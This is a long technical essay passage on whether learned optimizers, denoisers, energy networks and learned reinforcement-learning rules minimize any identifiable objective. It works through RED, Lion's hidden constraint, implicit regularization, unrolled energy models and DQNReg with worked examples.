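Researchers in image restoration ran into this problem with a popular method. Image restoration usually combines a measurement term with a prior, often written as a regularizer, or penalty on implausible images. Good regularizers are hard to write, but good denoisers, programs that remove noise from an image, are easy to get. Romano, Elad and Milanfar therefore built a regularizer from a denoiser D:

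ρ(x) = ½ xᵀ(x − D(x)).

Regularization by denoising (RED) treats x − D(x), the part of the image x that the denoiser D would remove, as the gradient of its regularizer. It gave excellent results in sharpening blurred images and increasing their resolution.

Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, showed that this explanation of its success was wrong. The true gradient is

∇ρ(x) = x − ½D(x) − ½J(x)ᵀx,

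where J is the denoiser's Jacobian. It equals x − D(x) only if J is symmetric and the denoiser is locally homogeneous, meaning that when all the pixel values rise by a small percentage, the output rises by the same percentage. They also proved that a better formula for ρ wouldn't help. If the Jacobian isn't symmetric, no regularizer whatsoever has the gradient x − D(x). The proof is short. If such a ρ existed, D would be the gradient of ½‖x‖² − ρ(x), and its Jacobian would have to be symmetric.

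They then measured the asymmetry of six denoisers on 17 small image patches. Their measure divides the squared size of J − Jᵀ by the squared size of J, so it is 0 for a symmetric Jacobian and can't exceed 4.

| Denoiser | How people made it | Average asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelet thresholding | By hand | 0.000 |
| Median filter | By hand | 1.50 |
| Non-local means | By hand | 0.250 |
| BM3D | By hand | 1.22 |
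| TNRD | By training a network | 0.0378 |
| DnCNN | By training a network | 0.0172 |

Reehorst and Schniter describe all but the first as far from symmetric. For DnCNN, the mismatch is about 13% of the Jacobian's size (the square root of 0.0172), which is enough to rule out an exact potential. But the two trained networks were much closer to symmetric than the other denoisers that failed, so training does not cause the asymmetry. The theorem also doesn't measure how far a field is from a gradient, and a nearly symmetric denoiser may behave almost as if it had a regularizer.

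Wavelet thresholding has a symmetric Jacobian, so a regularizer with the gradient x − D(x) does exist. But it isn't the ρ that Romano and colleagues wrote down, because the denoiser isn't homogeneous enough. A rule can therefore minimize a function other than the one its designers intended.

Reehorst and Schniter also used RED with a median filter to clean a noisy starfish image, and recorded the cost it was supposed to minimize during a single run. The method converged as expected, but the cost did not fall along the way. Shortening every step that raised the cost, a common safeguard, would therefore have meant monitoring the wrong quantity.

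The result has held up. The survey *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (Tan, Mukherjee and Tang, 2025) calls the original view of RED "incorrect" and the impossibility theorem "remarkable". It describes RED instead as a search for a fixed point, an image at which the pull of the measurement balances the pull of the denoiser. One version of RED is guaranteed to reach such a point if one exists and the denoiser never moves two images further apart. This is a weaker guarantee than minimization, and the survey ranks convergence to a fixed point as by far the weakest kind. But it shows that a method can reach a definite answer without minimizing any function.

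A perfect denoiser would have a potential. For noise of variance σ², the denoiser with the smallest average squared error satisfies

D(x) − x = σ²∇log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability density of noisy images. Its corrections go uphill toward more probable images. A network trained to imitate this denoiser is imitating a gradient, but small errors in the imitation can make its Jacobian asymmetric. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, report that the Jacobian of a learned denoiser in current image generators is still "not perfectly symmetric".

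Researchers often assume symmetry anyway. In *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Denoiser Driven Iterative Regularization*, Bajpai, Giri and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that RED doesn't minimize its stated cost in general, but they assume a symmetric Jacobian in their own theory. Two of the three denoisers in their experiments, the median filter and TNRD, had failed the 2018 test. They expect their main results to hold without the assumption, which is plausible because their algorithm uses only D, not the value of ρ.

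The theorem also applies to Putzky and Welling's Recurrent Inference Machine. Unless designers build the network to have a potential, there may be no function implicit in its weights that could be called its prior.

### An objective can fall without being a potential

It would be a mistake to conclude that a rule without a potential has no objective. Take

f(θ) = ½θᵀHθ, with H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]],

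which works out to θ₁² + θ₁θ₂ + θ₂². At θ = (1, 0), f is 1 and its gradient is (2, 1). Now let the rule apply the function tanh to each entry of the gradient and step in the opposite direction. Since tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, this is a soft form of the clipping that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in learned optimizers. The step is

u = −(tanh 2, tanh 1) ≈ −(0.96, 0.76).

The slope of tanh is about 0.07 at 2 and 0.42 at 1. Multiplying the rows of H by these slopes gives the Jacobian of the step:

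[[−0.14, −0.07], [−0.42, −0.84]].

The off-diagonal entries differ, so the rule doesn't follow the gradient of any function. We can confirm this by trying to construct such a function, V. From (0, 0) to (2, 1), V would rise by 2.64 if θ₁ changed first but by 2.60 if θ₂ changed first, which is impossible because the change in a function's value between two points doesn't depend on the path.

Yet f falls. To first order, it changes at the rate

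∇f · u = −(2 × 0.964 + 1 × 0.762) ≈ −2.69.

A step of one-tenth this length lowers f from 1 to about 0.75. A short enough step lowers f from every other point except the minimum too, because tanh g always has the same sign as g, so every nonzero term in the sum lowers f. The rule minimizes f without following the gradient of f or of any other function.

Ordinary engineering choices have the same effect. If θ₂ has three times the learning rate of θ₁, the off-diagonal entries for this f become −1 and −3, so the update no longer has a potential. Measuring θ₂ in units √3 times as large restores the potential. The result of the symmetry test therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Whether f falls does not, and it is usually more useful to know for someone who wants to understand what an optimizer achieves.

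Here f is a Lyapunov function, meaning a quantity that the process never increases. Finding such a function after the fact is limited evidence about a process's objective, because a process that settles down usually has many of them, just as squared and absolute distance both fitted the thermostat. The function f is less arbitrary because the user chose it in advance and the rule uses its gradient.

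A learned rule may not lower even the f the user supplied. In *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) trained a network to solve least-squares problems using a fixed number of layers, each acting as one step. Training scored only the last layer's answer. The network's estimates moved in seemingly random and even opposite directions, then jumped close to the solution in the last layer or two. When noise was added at the third step, the final estimate was further from the solution than the starting point, whereas gradient descent recovered from the same disturbance.

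The number of layers left could serve as a Lyapunov function for this network, since it falls by one at every step, but it would be as uninformative as the function that scores a program for printing 7. Changing the training is more useful. Hadou and colleagues required each layer to reduce either the size of the gradient or the distance to the solution by a set fraction, on average over the training problems. Networks trained this way approached the solution steadily and were robust to the added noise. The people who train a learned rule can therefore partly control whether it descends on f at every step.

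### Why memory changes the question

Most learned optimizers have a memory, so the current candidate alone doesn't determine the next step. Momentum is the simplest example. Suppose each step is 0.9 times the previous step minus 0.1 times the gradient, and the optimizer starts from rest at θ = 0 with the objective (θ − 3)².

| Candidate θ | Last step v | Loss (θ − 3)² | Loss + 4.5v² |
|---|---|---|---|
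| 0 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 5.76 | 7.38 |
| 1.62 | 1.02 | 1.90 | 6.59 |
| 2.81 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 6.45 |
| 3.93 | 1.11 | 0.86 | 6.42 |
| 4.74 | 0.82 | 3.03 | 6.02 |

The candidate approaches 3, overshoots it and climbs the other side, then later moves back through the same values in the opposite direction. A function of θ alone can't decrease in both directions over the same values, so neither the loss nor any other function that ignores v can be a Lyapunov function here.

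The quantity in the last column never rises. It is like the total energy of a ball rolling in a bowl, with the loss as the height and 4.5v² as the energy of motion. The ball's height can turn into speed and back, but friction steadily reduces the total. Algebra shows that each step lowers the total by 0.045(2(θ − 3) + v)², which is never negative. For any given θ, the total is smallest when v is zero, where it equals the loss. A process that drives the total to its minimum therefore also minimizes the loss, even though the loss goes up and down on the way.

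Engineers who know a Lyapunov function for an update rule can use it during training. *An Abstract Lyapunov Control Optimizer* (2024) describes algorithms that choose each step size so that the function falls, which extends a standard safeguard for gradient descent to rules with memory. Finding such a function is difficult. *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (2026) notes that existing approaches rely on hand-designed templates or prior insight. Its more systematic method has produced four new proofs, but it starts from an exact proof that the algorithm converges. A trained network with dozens of memory units per weight usually has no such proof, so the lack of a known Lyapunov function for a learned optimizer is only weak evidence that none exists.

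### Lion and the problem nobody wrote down

The optimizer Lion shows that an update rule can have an objective its discoverers didn't know about. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimizer written as a short program instead of a neural network. They started with 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each round, the search made a variant of a good program by inserting, deleting or altering one statement, then removed the oldest program. A program's score was how well a small model did on held-out data after training with it for at most 20 minutes on one chip.

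A random search of more than two million programs found none that performed nearly as well as AdamW. The evolutionary search, including its restarts, took about 3,000 days of computing on TPU chips. The researchers then tested promising programs on larger tasks, because many had become too specialized to the small tasks.

The winning program still contained odd leftovers, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine whose result nothing used. After simplification, it came down to two lines:

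θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ε[sign(β₁mₜ + (1 − β₁)gₜ) + λθₜ]

mₜ₊₁ = β₂mₜ + (1 − β₂)gₜ

Here g is the gradient, m is a running average of gradients, ε is the learning rate, and β₁ and β₂ are normally 0.9 and 0.99. The sign function turns each entry into −1, 0 or 1, so every weight moves by the same amount however large its gradient is. The weight decay term λθ pulls each weight toward zero by a small fraction of its size. Lion matched or beat AdamW on many image and language tasks while using less memory, and Google adopted it for a system that predicts clicks on search ads.

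Anyone could read these two lines, but nobody could say what they minimized. Eight months later, Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, gave the answer. Lion solves

minimize f(θ) subject to |θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight θᵢ.

The limit arises because Lion's sign term can push a weight θ with a strength of at most 1, while weight decay pulls it toward zero with a strength of λ|θ|. Once |θ| exceeds 1/λ, the pull is stronger than any possible push, so the weight shrinks whatever the gradient is. For example, if f(θ) = (θ − 3)² and λ = 0.5, the limit is 2, and Lion settles there instead of at the minimum, 3. With λ = 0.25, the limit rises to 4, so Lion reaches 3 as it would without weight decay.

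Lion's limit changes the answer only when the minimum of the loss lies beyond it. A reader of the code might expect something else, because weight decay resembles a penalty of ½λθ² added to the loss, and such a penalty always shifts the answer a little. With that penalty, the minimum would be at 2.4 for λ = 0.5 and at about 2.67 for λ = 0.25.

The proof has two stages. Outside the limits, the distance to the allowed region shrinks exponentially. Inside, for very small steps, Lion never increases

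H(θ, m) = f(θ) + c Σᵢ(|mᵢ| + λθᵢmᵢ),

where c is a positive constant that depends on the settings. As with momentum, this is a function of the weights and the memory together. The added terms can't be negative inside the limits, and they vanish when m is zero, so minimizing H amounts to minimizing f within the limits. Chen, Liu and colleagues say they found H by working backward from two inequalities "with some guesswork". For a neural network as f, the guarantee covers only points where the slope offers no further allowed improvement, which may not be the best point overall.

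Their experiments confirmed the prediction. When they trained an image classifier with λ = 10, all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 within about 200 steps. With λ = 20, the weights stayed within 0.05 of zero, and without weight decay they kept growing.

The limit doesn't matter in every run. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that a weight can't get beyond three-quarters of the limit if it starts within half of it and the run lasts at most 1/(2ελ) steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.5, this covers runs of up to 10,000 steps. Such a run in effect minimizes f alone, so the same two lines of code can solve a constrained or an unconstrained problem, depending on when the user stops.

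Lion is evidence for both sides of the dispute over hidden objectives. A search produced its update rule, which imposes a constraint that nobody had chosen and that wasn't apparent from reading the rule. But mathematicians later worked out the constraint, which is simple and exact, and users can control it through λ. Their work was easier because the rule is only two lines long. An LSTM optimizer has thousands of weights instead, and there may be no comparably simple statement about it to discover.

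### Hand-written rules have hidden preferences too

Lion inherited its weight decay from AdamW, a hand-written optimizer with a similar hidden constraint. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, cite a proof that whenever AdamW converges, it also solves a constrained problem. They extend the analysis of Lion to Muon, which is also hand-written. With weight decay, Muon limits each weight matrix's spectral norm to 1/λ (the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input). In their illustration, the loss goes up and down, while one Lyapunov function falls until the weights are within the limit and another falls from then on.

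Small edits to a rule can change the constraint or remove it. *LionMuon* (2026) describes an optimizer that alternates between Lion steps and Muon steps, so the allowed region alternates between a larger one and a smaller one inside it. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) applies decay to a weight only when the optimizer is already moving that weight toward zero. This adds only one condition to the decay term, but the resulting Lyapunov function no longer contains the term that produced the constraint, so the rule goes back to minimizing f.

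Even plain gradient descent has a hidden preference, which comes from taking steps of finite length. In *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020), Barrett and Dherin showed that gradient descent with step size α closely follows the path that infinitely small steps would take on a modified loss,

f(θ) + (α/4)‖∇f(θ)‖².

The extra term penalizes points where f is steep. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimum of f with zero loss remains a minimum. But the term can affect which of these minima the optimizer reaches.

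The function f(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)² is zero wherever xy = 1. From (3, 0), gradient descent with tiny steps ends near (3.02, 0.33), because x² − y² stays almost constant along the way. With a step size of 0.2, it ends near (2.87, 0.35), where the weights are smaller overall, even though the code contains no penalty on large weights. With step size α, each step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − α²(xy − 1)², which brings x and y slightly closer in size.

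In a 2025 position paper, *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu and colleagues argued from such effects that optimizers differ in the kind of solution they reach as well as in speed, and that researchers should design them with those solutions in mind. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) makes the first claim precise for Lion and its relatives by characterizing which zero-loss solutions each can reach.

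The learned optimizer that drifted toward (0, 0) on ½(x − y)² is another such case. Metz and colleagues call the effect implicit regularization. Plain gradient descent does not drift this way because it keeps x + y constant, and the extra term Barrett and Dherin found only makes the valley along x = y steeper.

The drift depends on which inputs the optimizer receives. Adding 100 to both x and y changes neither the loss nor the gradient, so a rule that receives only gradients, like the 2016 LSTM, would follow the same path shifted by 100 in each coordinate. It therefore can't learn to move toward the origin. The optimizer of Metz and colleagues also receives the training and validation losses and the current value of each weight, so it can learn to shrink weights.

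AdamW would also drift toward (0, 0). Once x equals y, the gradient is zero and only weight decay acts, shrinking both by the same fraction. But a user of AdamW can see the weight decay coefficient λ in the code and set it to zero. In the learned optimizer, the pull toward (0, 0) is spread through the trained weights. Removing it would require finding the weights responsible or retraining the optimizer with a different outer objective.

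The evidence is not yet enough to call this pull a second objective, because it consists of paths on one function of two variables, and many penalties would produce similar paths. To count as a second objective, a penalty should also predict where the optimizer ends up on problems that weren't used to choose the penalty. Lion's constraint does this, since its limit of 1/λ comes from the update rule alone and correctly predicted the range of the weights in an image classifier.

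## Whether an objective keeps its meaning when trained together with its optimizer

Nobody had written down Lion's constraint, so researchers had to work it out from the update rule. By contrast, some learned objectives are separate functions that anyone can evaluate and plot, but they are hard to interpret because the model's answers don't lie at their lowest points. This can happen when an objective is trained only on the quality of the answers that one particular optimizer reaches with it.

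Suppose the right answer to a question is 3. A model starts at y = 0 and takes two gradient-descent steps, with a step size of 0.1, on a learned energy E(y). Training changes E to reduce the error between the final y and 3. Very different energies bring that error to zero.

| Energy E(y) | Lowest point | Answer after 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5(y − 3)² | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
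| (y − 25/3)² | 8.33 | 3 | 7.44 | 8.33 |
| −15y | None | 3 | 15 | 150 |

Someone who inspected the second energy would conclude that the model is looking for 8.33. The third has no lowest point at all. The formula for the answer after T steps shows why training accepts all three:

y_T = y₀ − α[E′(y₀) + E′(y₁) + ... + E′(y_T₋₁)],

where E′ is the slope of the energy and α the step size. Here the two slopes have to add up to −30, and any energy with such slopes gives the right answer. The slope at the answer itself, E′(y_T), isn't in the sum. At a minimum this slope would be zero, but the training loss gives no credit for that.

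### Energy networks and unrolling

Many predictions have parts that depend on one another, such as the labels of the words in a sentence. A network that predicts each label separately can miss these dependencies. In *Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (2015), Belanger and McCallum used a deep network to assign a single energy to a whole candidate answer, and made predictions by adjusting the answer with gradient descent to lower its energy. If the energy has its intended meaning, experts can build in what they know about good answers, add several energies together, or restrict the search to answers that obey certain rules.

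They first trained these networks by requiring the correct answer to have a lower energy than every other answer, by a margin that grew with how wrong the other answer was. An energy that meets this condition has its lowest point at the correct answer, regardless of which optimizer is used. But training has to find the answers that violate the condition, and the search may miss them when the energy is complicated.

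Belanger, Yang and McCallum (2017), in *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, reported that this method was unstable on harder tasks. They replaced it with unrolling, which backpropagates the error of the final answer through a fixed number of descent steps and into the energy. They considered replacing gradient descent with the learned update rule of Andrychowicz and colleagues, but decided against it because it "diminishes the semantics of the energy." A recurrent network can turn the same gradient into many different steps, so it would be hard to predict from the energy alone where the model ends up.

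The connection between energy and answer is simpler with plain descent, but it still depends on the number of steps. Belanger and colleagues acknowledged that with few steps "we lose the contract" that the model is minimizing its energy. They thought this might be acceptable if the predictions were accurate. They also found it important to use the same number of steps during and after training.

Belanger and colleagues' results on depth images from a Kinect sensor suggest that a lower energy didn't reliably mean a better image. The energy combined the distance from the noisy image with a learned measure of how plausible the cleaned image was. Models trained with three descent steps did better than models trained with 20, which often smoothed the images too much. The best energy network scored 40.4 on a standard scale of image quality, compared with 36.3 for an earlier unrolled system. Belanger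 and colleagues suggested that a short unrolled computation may simply be easier to train, but they also pointed to earlier work in which minimizing a similar energy more thoroughly didn't always give better images.

A second experiment gives a more favorable picture. The task was to identify who did what to whom in a sentence, where certain pairs of labels can't occur together. Belanger and colleagues wrote an energy term for each such pair,

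c × softplus(a + b − 1),

where a and b, between 0 and 1, are the strengths of the two labels and softplus is a smooth function that rises once its input passes zero. Training set only the factor c. With a baseline model that lacked these terms, repairing the labels with a dedicated constraint solver gave a score of 80.0, against 79.7 with simple repairs. With the energy network, both kinds of repair gave 80.7, which Belanger and colleagues attributed to an energy that already discouraged forbidden pairs. People had fixed the form of these terms in advance, so training had little room to change what they meant.

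### A curve that the energy doesn't follow

In *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method*, Amos and Yarats (2019) devised a test small enough that the entire energy function can be plotted. The model had to learn the curve y = x sin(x) for x between 0 and 2π. A neural network assigned an energy to each pair (x, y). For a given x, the model started at y = 0 and took ten optimizer steps to lower the energy. Training reduced the squared error of the final y. If the energy is lowest along the curve, a plot of it should show a valley there.

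Amos and Yarats trained the model with two inner optimizers. One was gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. The other was based on the cross-entropy method, which draws 100 values of y from a bell curve, keeps the ten with the lowest energy, fits a new bell curve to those ten and repeats. They replaced the sharp cutoff at ten with gradual weights so that training could backpropagate through the search.

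Both models reached the same training loss but learned very different energies. The sampling model's energy had a valley along the curve. The gradient-descent model's energy sloped from y = 0 toward the right answer but did not need to have a minimum there. When Amos and Yarats changed the number of steps without retraining, the gradient-descent model's predictions quickly became unreasonable.

It is easy to write down an energy that behaves this way. Ten steps of size 0.1 add up to 1, so the final y is minus the average slope along the path. Take

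E(x, y) = −y · x sin(x).

For each x, this energy is a straight line in y with slope −x sin(x), so ten steps end exactly on the curve. At x = 3π/2, the curve is at −4.71. The model predicts −4.24 after nine steps, −4.71 after ten, −5.18 after eleven and −9.42 after 20. The trained network may not have learned this exact energy, but this energy would have achieved a perfect training loss.

Exarchos, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *NOVAS*, repeated the experiment and found the same mismatch. They wrote that the gradient-descent result looked more like ordinary regression than a search for a low-energy answer. With the straight-line energy, this is literally true, because the network just computes x sin(x) and passes it on as a slope.

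### Why training compensates for a poor optimizer

Exarchos and colleagues call the inner optimization "faulty" and suggest that the energy network learns to compensate for it. Suppose the energy at x = 3π/2 starts out correct, as (y + 4.71)². Ten steps of gradient descent cover only 89% of the distance to the minimum, so the model predicts −4.21 even though the energy is correct. Training can then reduce the loss to zero either by making the energy steeper, which leaves the minimum in the right place, or by moving the minimum to the wrong place, −5.28.

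Sampling makes this kind of compensation harder. On a straight line, the plain cross-entropy method also moves downhill, but the ten best samples lie closer together than the original hundred, so the bell curve narrows each round. The search stops about three of its initial standard deviations from the start. A steeper line doesn't change this, because the method uses only the ranking of the samples. Training therefore can't use the slope to control how far the search goes, and the most obvious way to make it stop at −4.71 is to put a valley there.

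The valley is still not guaranteed, since the search on the straight line stops at a point that isn't a minimum. Amos and Yarats warned that their method can overfit to its own settings, in less obvious ways than gradient descent does.

Exarchos and colleagues used a different sampling method, which moves the current guess toward an average of all the samples, giving more weight to those with lower energy. This method also produced a valley in the right place, and its predictions stayed accurate when they changed the number of rounds. They trained one version by backpropagating through all ten rounds and another by backpropagating through only the last. Both produced the valley, so the sampling probably mattered more than the number of rounds they backpropagated through. The last-round version ran about five times as fast as the method of Amos and Yarats.

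This example is a single curve with one input and one output, chosen because it is easy to plot. It proves that good predictions don't guarantee a meaningful energy, but it doesn't show that training through unrolled descent usually makes the energy meaningless. Universal Planning Networks, also trained by unrolling, solved more tasks when they took four times as many planning steps. That would be surprising if their learned distance were as badly distorted as the energy for x sin(x).

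### Keeping the energy honest

Several changes to training would rule out the straight line. Amos and Yarats mentioned starting from several points or varying the number of steps at random. The line gives the right answer after ten steps but the wrong one after nine or eleven, so varying the number would reveal the error. Belanger and colleagues suggested penalizing the slope of the energy at the final answer, which is the term missing from the sum of slopes. Neither group tested these ideas in the experiments described here.

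Belanger and colleagues used a loss that counts the error after every step, with more weight on later steps, because they wanted the model to reach good answers early. In the example where the answer is 3, this loss would be lowest for 5(y − 3)², the only one of the three energies that reaches 3 in one step and stays there. The loss still doesn't constrain what happens after the last training step.

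Another option is to train the energy without computing the loss on the optimizer's answer. The survey *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes deep value networks, which learn an energy by fitting it directly to the score of each candidate answer. A person can check such an energy against the scores of new candidates, whatever optimizer later uses it. Belanger and colleagues called this direction interesting, but saw an advantage in their own approach because it gives an energy "precisely tuned" to the procedure that will minimize it. This tuning improves the predictions, but it also makes the energy hard to interpret apart from that procedure.

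Training the objective separately also has a weakness, which Amos and Yarats encountered with two simulated robots, a cheetah and a walker. A learned model predicted each robot's movement and reward, and a search looked for actions with a high predicted reward. In one attempt, they trained a second network to propose promising sequences of actions while keeping the stored data fixed. The resulting controller failed on the simulated robot. It seemed to have found "holes in the model," places where the predicted reward was much too high. They solved this by collecting new data and updating the model while the second network trained.

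In a final stage, the researchers adjusted the reward model to increase the actual reward the robot collected, and no longer required the model to predict reward accurately. This helped the controller catch up with a full search while sampling a tenth as many action sequences. But the output still called "reward" was now tuned to make this particular search choose good actions, and no longer necessarily predicted reward.

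### Deep unfolding

Deep unfolding applies unrolled training to solvers that engineers already understand, such as the one behind LISTA. Shlezinger and colleagues present it as a way to keep the interpretability of classical solvers while gaining the flexibility of learning. They call these solvers interpretable because each step has a clear mathematical meaning and the intermediate values are often progressively better estimates of the answer. Whether a solver stays interpretable depends on what training is allowed to change, and they distinguish four designs.

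| What training sets | What remains of the written objective |
|---|---|
| Step sizes and other solver settings | The objective is unchanged |
| Parameters of the objective, separately at each step | Each step has its own objective |
| A learned correction to each step | The objective is still written down, but the corrected steps need not lower it |
| Small networks in place of some of the solver's calculations | Only the parts that the networks didn't replace |

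The claim is convincing for the first design. In one of their examples, a base station with many antennas has to decide quickly how to combine its signals to get as much data through as possible. Training leaves the engineers' formula for the data rate unchanged and chooses only the step sizes that give the highest rate after a fixed number of steps. Engineers can compute the rate after any step. A solver trained for one number of antennas often works for another.

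The second design is harder to judge. Let x be a noisy measurement of a number s that is often zero. A standard way to estimate s is to minimize

½(x − s)² + ρ|s|,

which has its lowest point at x − ρ when x is greater than ρ. Each step of the solver moves s halfway toward x and then shrinks it toward zero by ρ/2. Suppose that training picks ρ = 2 for the first step and ρ = 0 for the second. With x = 3 and a start at zero, the first step goes up to 1.5 and back to 0.5, and the second ends at 1.75. The first step's objective is lowest at 1 and the second's at 3, so the answer minimizes neither.

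A single objective with ρ = 1.25 would also give 1.75, but for x = 1 the same two steps end at 0.5, which would require ρ = 0.5. A different penalty on s could fit both answers, as is usually possible when s is a single number. When s contains many numbers, the symmetry test can rule out every penalty, as it did for most of the image denoisers. So a reader can explain each layer of such a network as a step on a known kind of objective but still be unable to name an objective for the whole network.

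An unfolded network's estimates don't necessarily improve from layer to layer, either. In the network that Hadou and colleagues studied, they improved steadily only once training required progress at every layer.

Shlezinger and colleagues point out that the written objective in deep unfolding is usually a stand-in for the real goal. The penalty ρ|s|, for example, replaces a count of nonzero values that would be much harder to minimize, and the whole formula only approximates what makes a restored image good. Training on examples of good results can bring the network closer to the real goal even as it departs from the written objective, which is a good reason to prefer the trained network. It also means that the designers' goal is described by the training loss rather than by the readable formula in each layer, which describes how the network computes its answer.

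### Update rules that choose what to predict

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Most methods also have the agent predict something to help it learn, typically the value of a situation. This value is the total future reward the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less. If a reward of 1 comes on the third move and each move of delay multiplies it by 0.9, the values before the three moves are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Agents commonly learn values by bootstrapping, which means correcting the prediction for one situation using the prediction for the next. In this example, the target for the value before the second move is 0.9 × 1.

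People chose to have agents predict value and wrote the loss that trains this prediction. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) leaves the choice of what to predict to training. In its method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs its action probabilities and a vector y of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. An LSTM processes a stretch of the agent's experience backward. At each moment it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, how strongly future rewards count, the probability of the action taken, and the vectors y for the current and next situations. It never receives the observation or which action was taken, so the same LSTM can train agents in completely different environments.

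For each moment the LSTM outputs a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ. The agent changes its weights to increase

π̂ log π(a|s) − c · KL(y ‖ ŷ),

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action it took, KL measures how far its vector is from the target, and c is a constant. A positive π̂ makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Anyone can read this formula and compute its value. But it only says that y should match ŷ, and the LSTM alone determines what ŷ is about. At the beginning the vector is useless, since it affects the agent's actions only after the LSTM has learned to use it when choosing π̂.

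Training the LSTM requires an outer objective, which is the reward that agents collect after learning with the rule. Oh and colleagues used 15 toy environments. Most were small grids with objects to collect, and in some the reward depended on a choice made long before. The outer training was unstable and needed additional penalties, including one on overly certain predictions, and a procedure that adjusted each agent's learning rate to its environment.

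LPG did better than A2C, a standard hand-written method, on most of the toy environments. Oh and colleagues also trained a version that learned how to change the actions but used ordinary values as its predictions. This version did much worse than the full method, so letting LPG learn what to predict was important to the result. They then tested LPG on Atari video games, which were not part of its training. It outperformed human players on 14 of them but did worse overall than A2C and more advanced methods.

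### What the invented predictions mean

To find out what the 30 numbers represented, Oh and colleagues fixed an agent's behavior in a grid world and let LPG update only its predictions. Some of the numbers became large near rewards and then in neighboring squares, much as value estimates do.

They then trained a small network to recover the true values from y and tested it on new grids. At 0.995, the discount factor used in training, it was almost as accurate as a standard method for learning values. It was also accurate at lower discount factors, down to 0.9, where the standard method's single number wasn't enough to recover the values. A reward 100 moves away keeps 61% of its weight at 0.995 and practically none at 0.9, so y held information about both the distant and the near future, although nobody had specified that it should.

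The study of y shows which information the predictions contained. It is weaker evidence about how the LSTM used that information, since a number can be recoverable from a vector without affecting the updates. The predictions also aren't guaranteed to converge. Standard methods provably converge to the correct values in simple settings, but a learned rule could make its predictions cycle or grow without limit. Oh and colleagues tested this in 128 grid worlds by starting from two different random sets of predictions in each, and the two sets became nearly identical every time. The predictions therefore had a stable meaning in these small worlds, even if training hadn't required one.

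In 2025, Oh and colleagues published a much larger version of the idea, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. A single network, which starts out random, defines the loss for both the actions and the predictions of a large population of agents, each in its own environment. The agents still make some predictions with a fixed meaning, such as the value of an action, along with others that have none. The outer training changes the shared network so that the agents perform better.

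The DiscoRL researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, after adding two sets of more demanding environments. The rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including some not used to discover them. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which describes a smaller project modeled on DiscoRL, the best version of Disco57 took about 600 million steps per game to discover, or 34.2 billion in all.

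Oh and colleagues found that the new predictions in DiscoRL don't simply reproduce values but pick out events in the moderately near future, such as large rewards and changes in how uncertain the agent will be about its next action. A separate experiment suggests that parts of this kind matter most when a task is hard. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compares Disco with and without its auxiliary components on Catch, a simple grid game. The final scores differed by at most 0.02 on an 8 × 8 grid, but on a 16 × 16 grid the version without these components ended between 0.43 and 0.76 lower.

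Descriptions such as "large rewards ahead" came from analyzing the finished rule. They hold in the environments where researchers examined it but may not hold in very different ones. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the question of how Disco103, which was discovered with agents that learned alone, behaves when a teammate is learning at the same time.

### Learned losses that people can read

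Training can also produce a loss in the form of a formula. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for losses built from at most 20 operations, such as addition, multiplication and taking a maximum. They used each loss to train agents in a few simple environments and scored it by the average reward the agents collected while learning. Their evolutionary search, similar to the one that found Lion, tried about 20,000 formulas in three days on 300 processors.

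Starting from random formulas, one search rediscovered the loss behind DQN, a well-known hand-written method:

δ², where δ = Q − (r + γ max Q′).

Q is the predicted value of the action taken, r the reward, γ the discount factor, and max Q′ the highest predicted value in the next situation. The loss has its standard meaning because it is lowest when the prediction equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation.

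When the search started from DQN instead, it found a loss that Co-Reyes and colleagues named DQNReg:

δ² + 0.1Q.

DQNReg matched or beat DQN on nearly all the simple environments, including ones not used in the search. It also did better on the four Atari games that Co-Reyes and colleagues reported, scoring 65,516 against DQN's 39,544 in Road Runner. They explained the new term as a correction for DQN's tendency to overestimate values, but found that DQNReg overcorrects, with predictions that stay well below the true values.

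Because the loss is a formula, a little algebra shows what these predictions do mean. Completing the square gives

δ² + 0.1Q = (δ + 0.05)² + terms that don't depend on Q,

since DQN treats the target r + γ max Q′ as fixed when it computes the gradient. Minimizing DQNReg is therefore the same as running DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward. The agent learns as if each move had a small cost. With γ = 0.99, this lowers the predicted value of a task that never ends by 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5.

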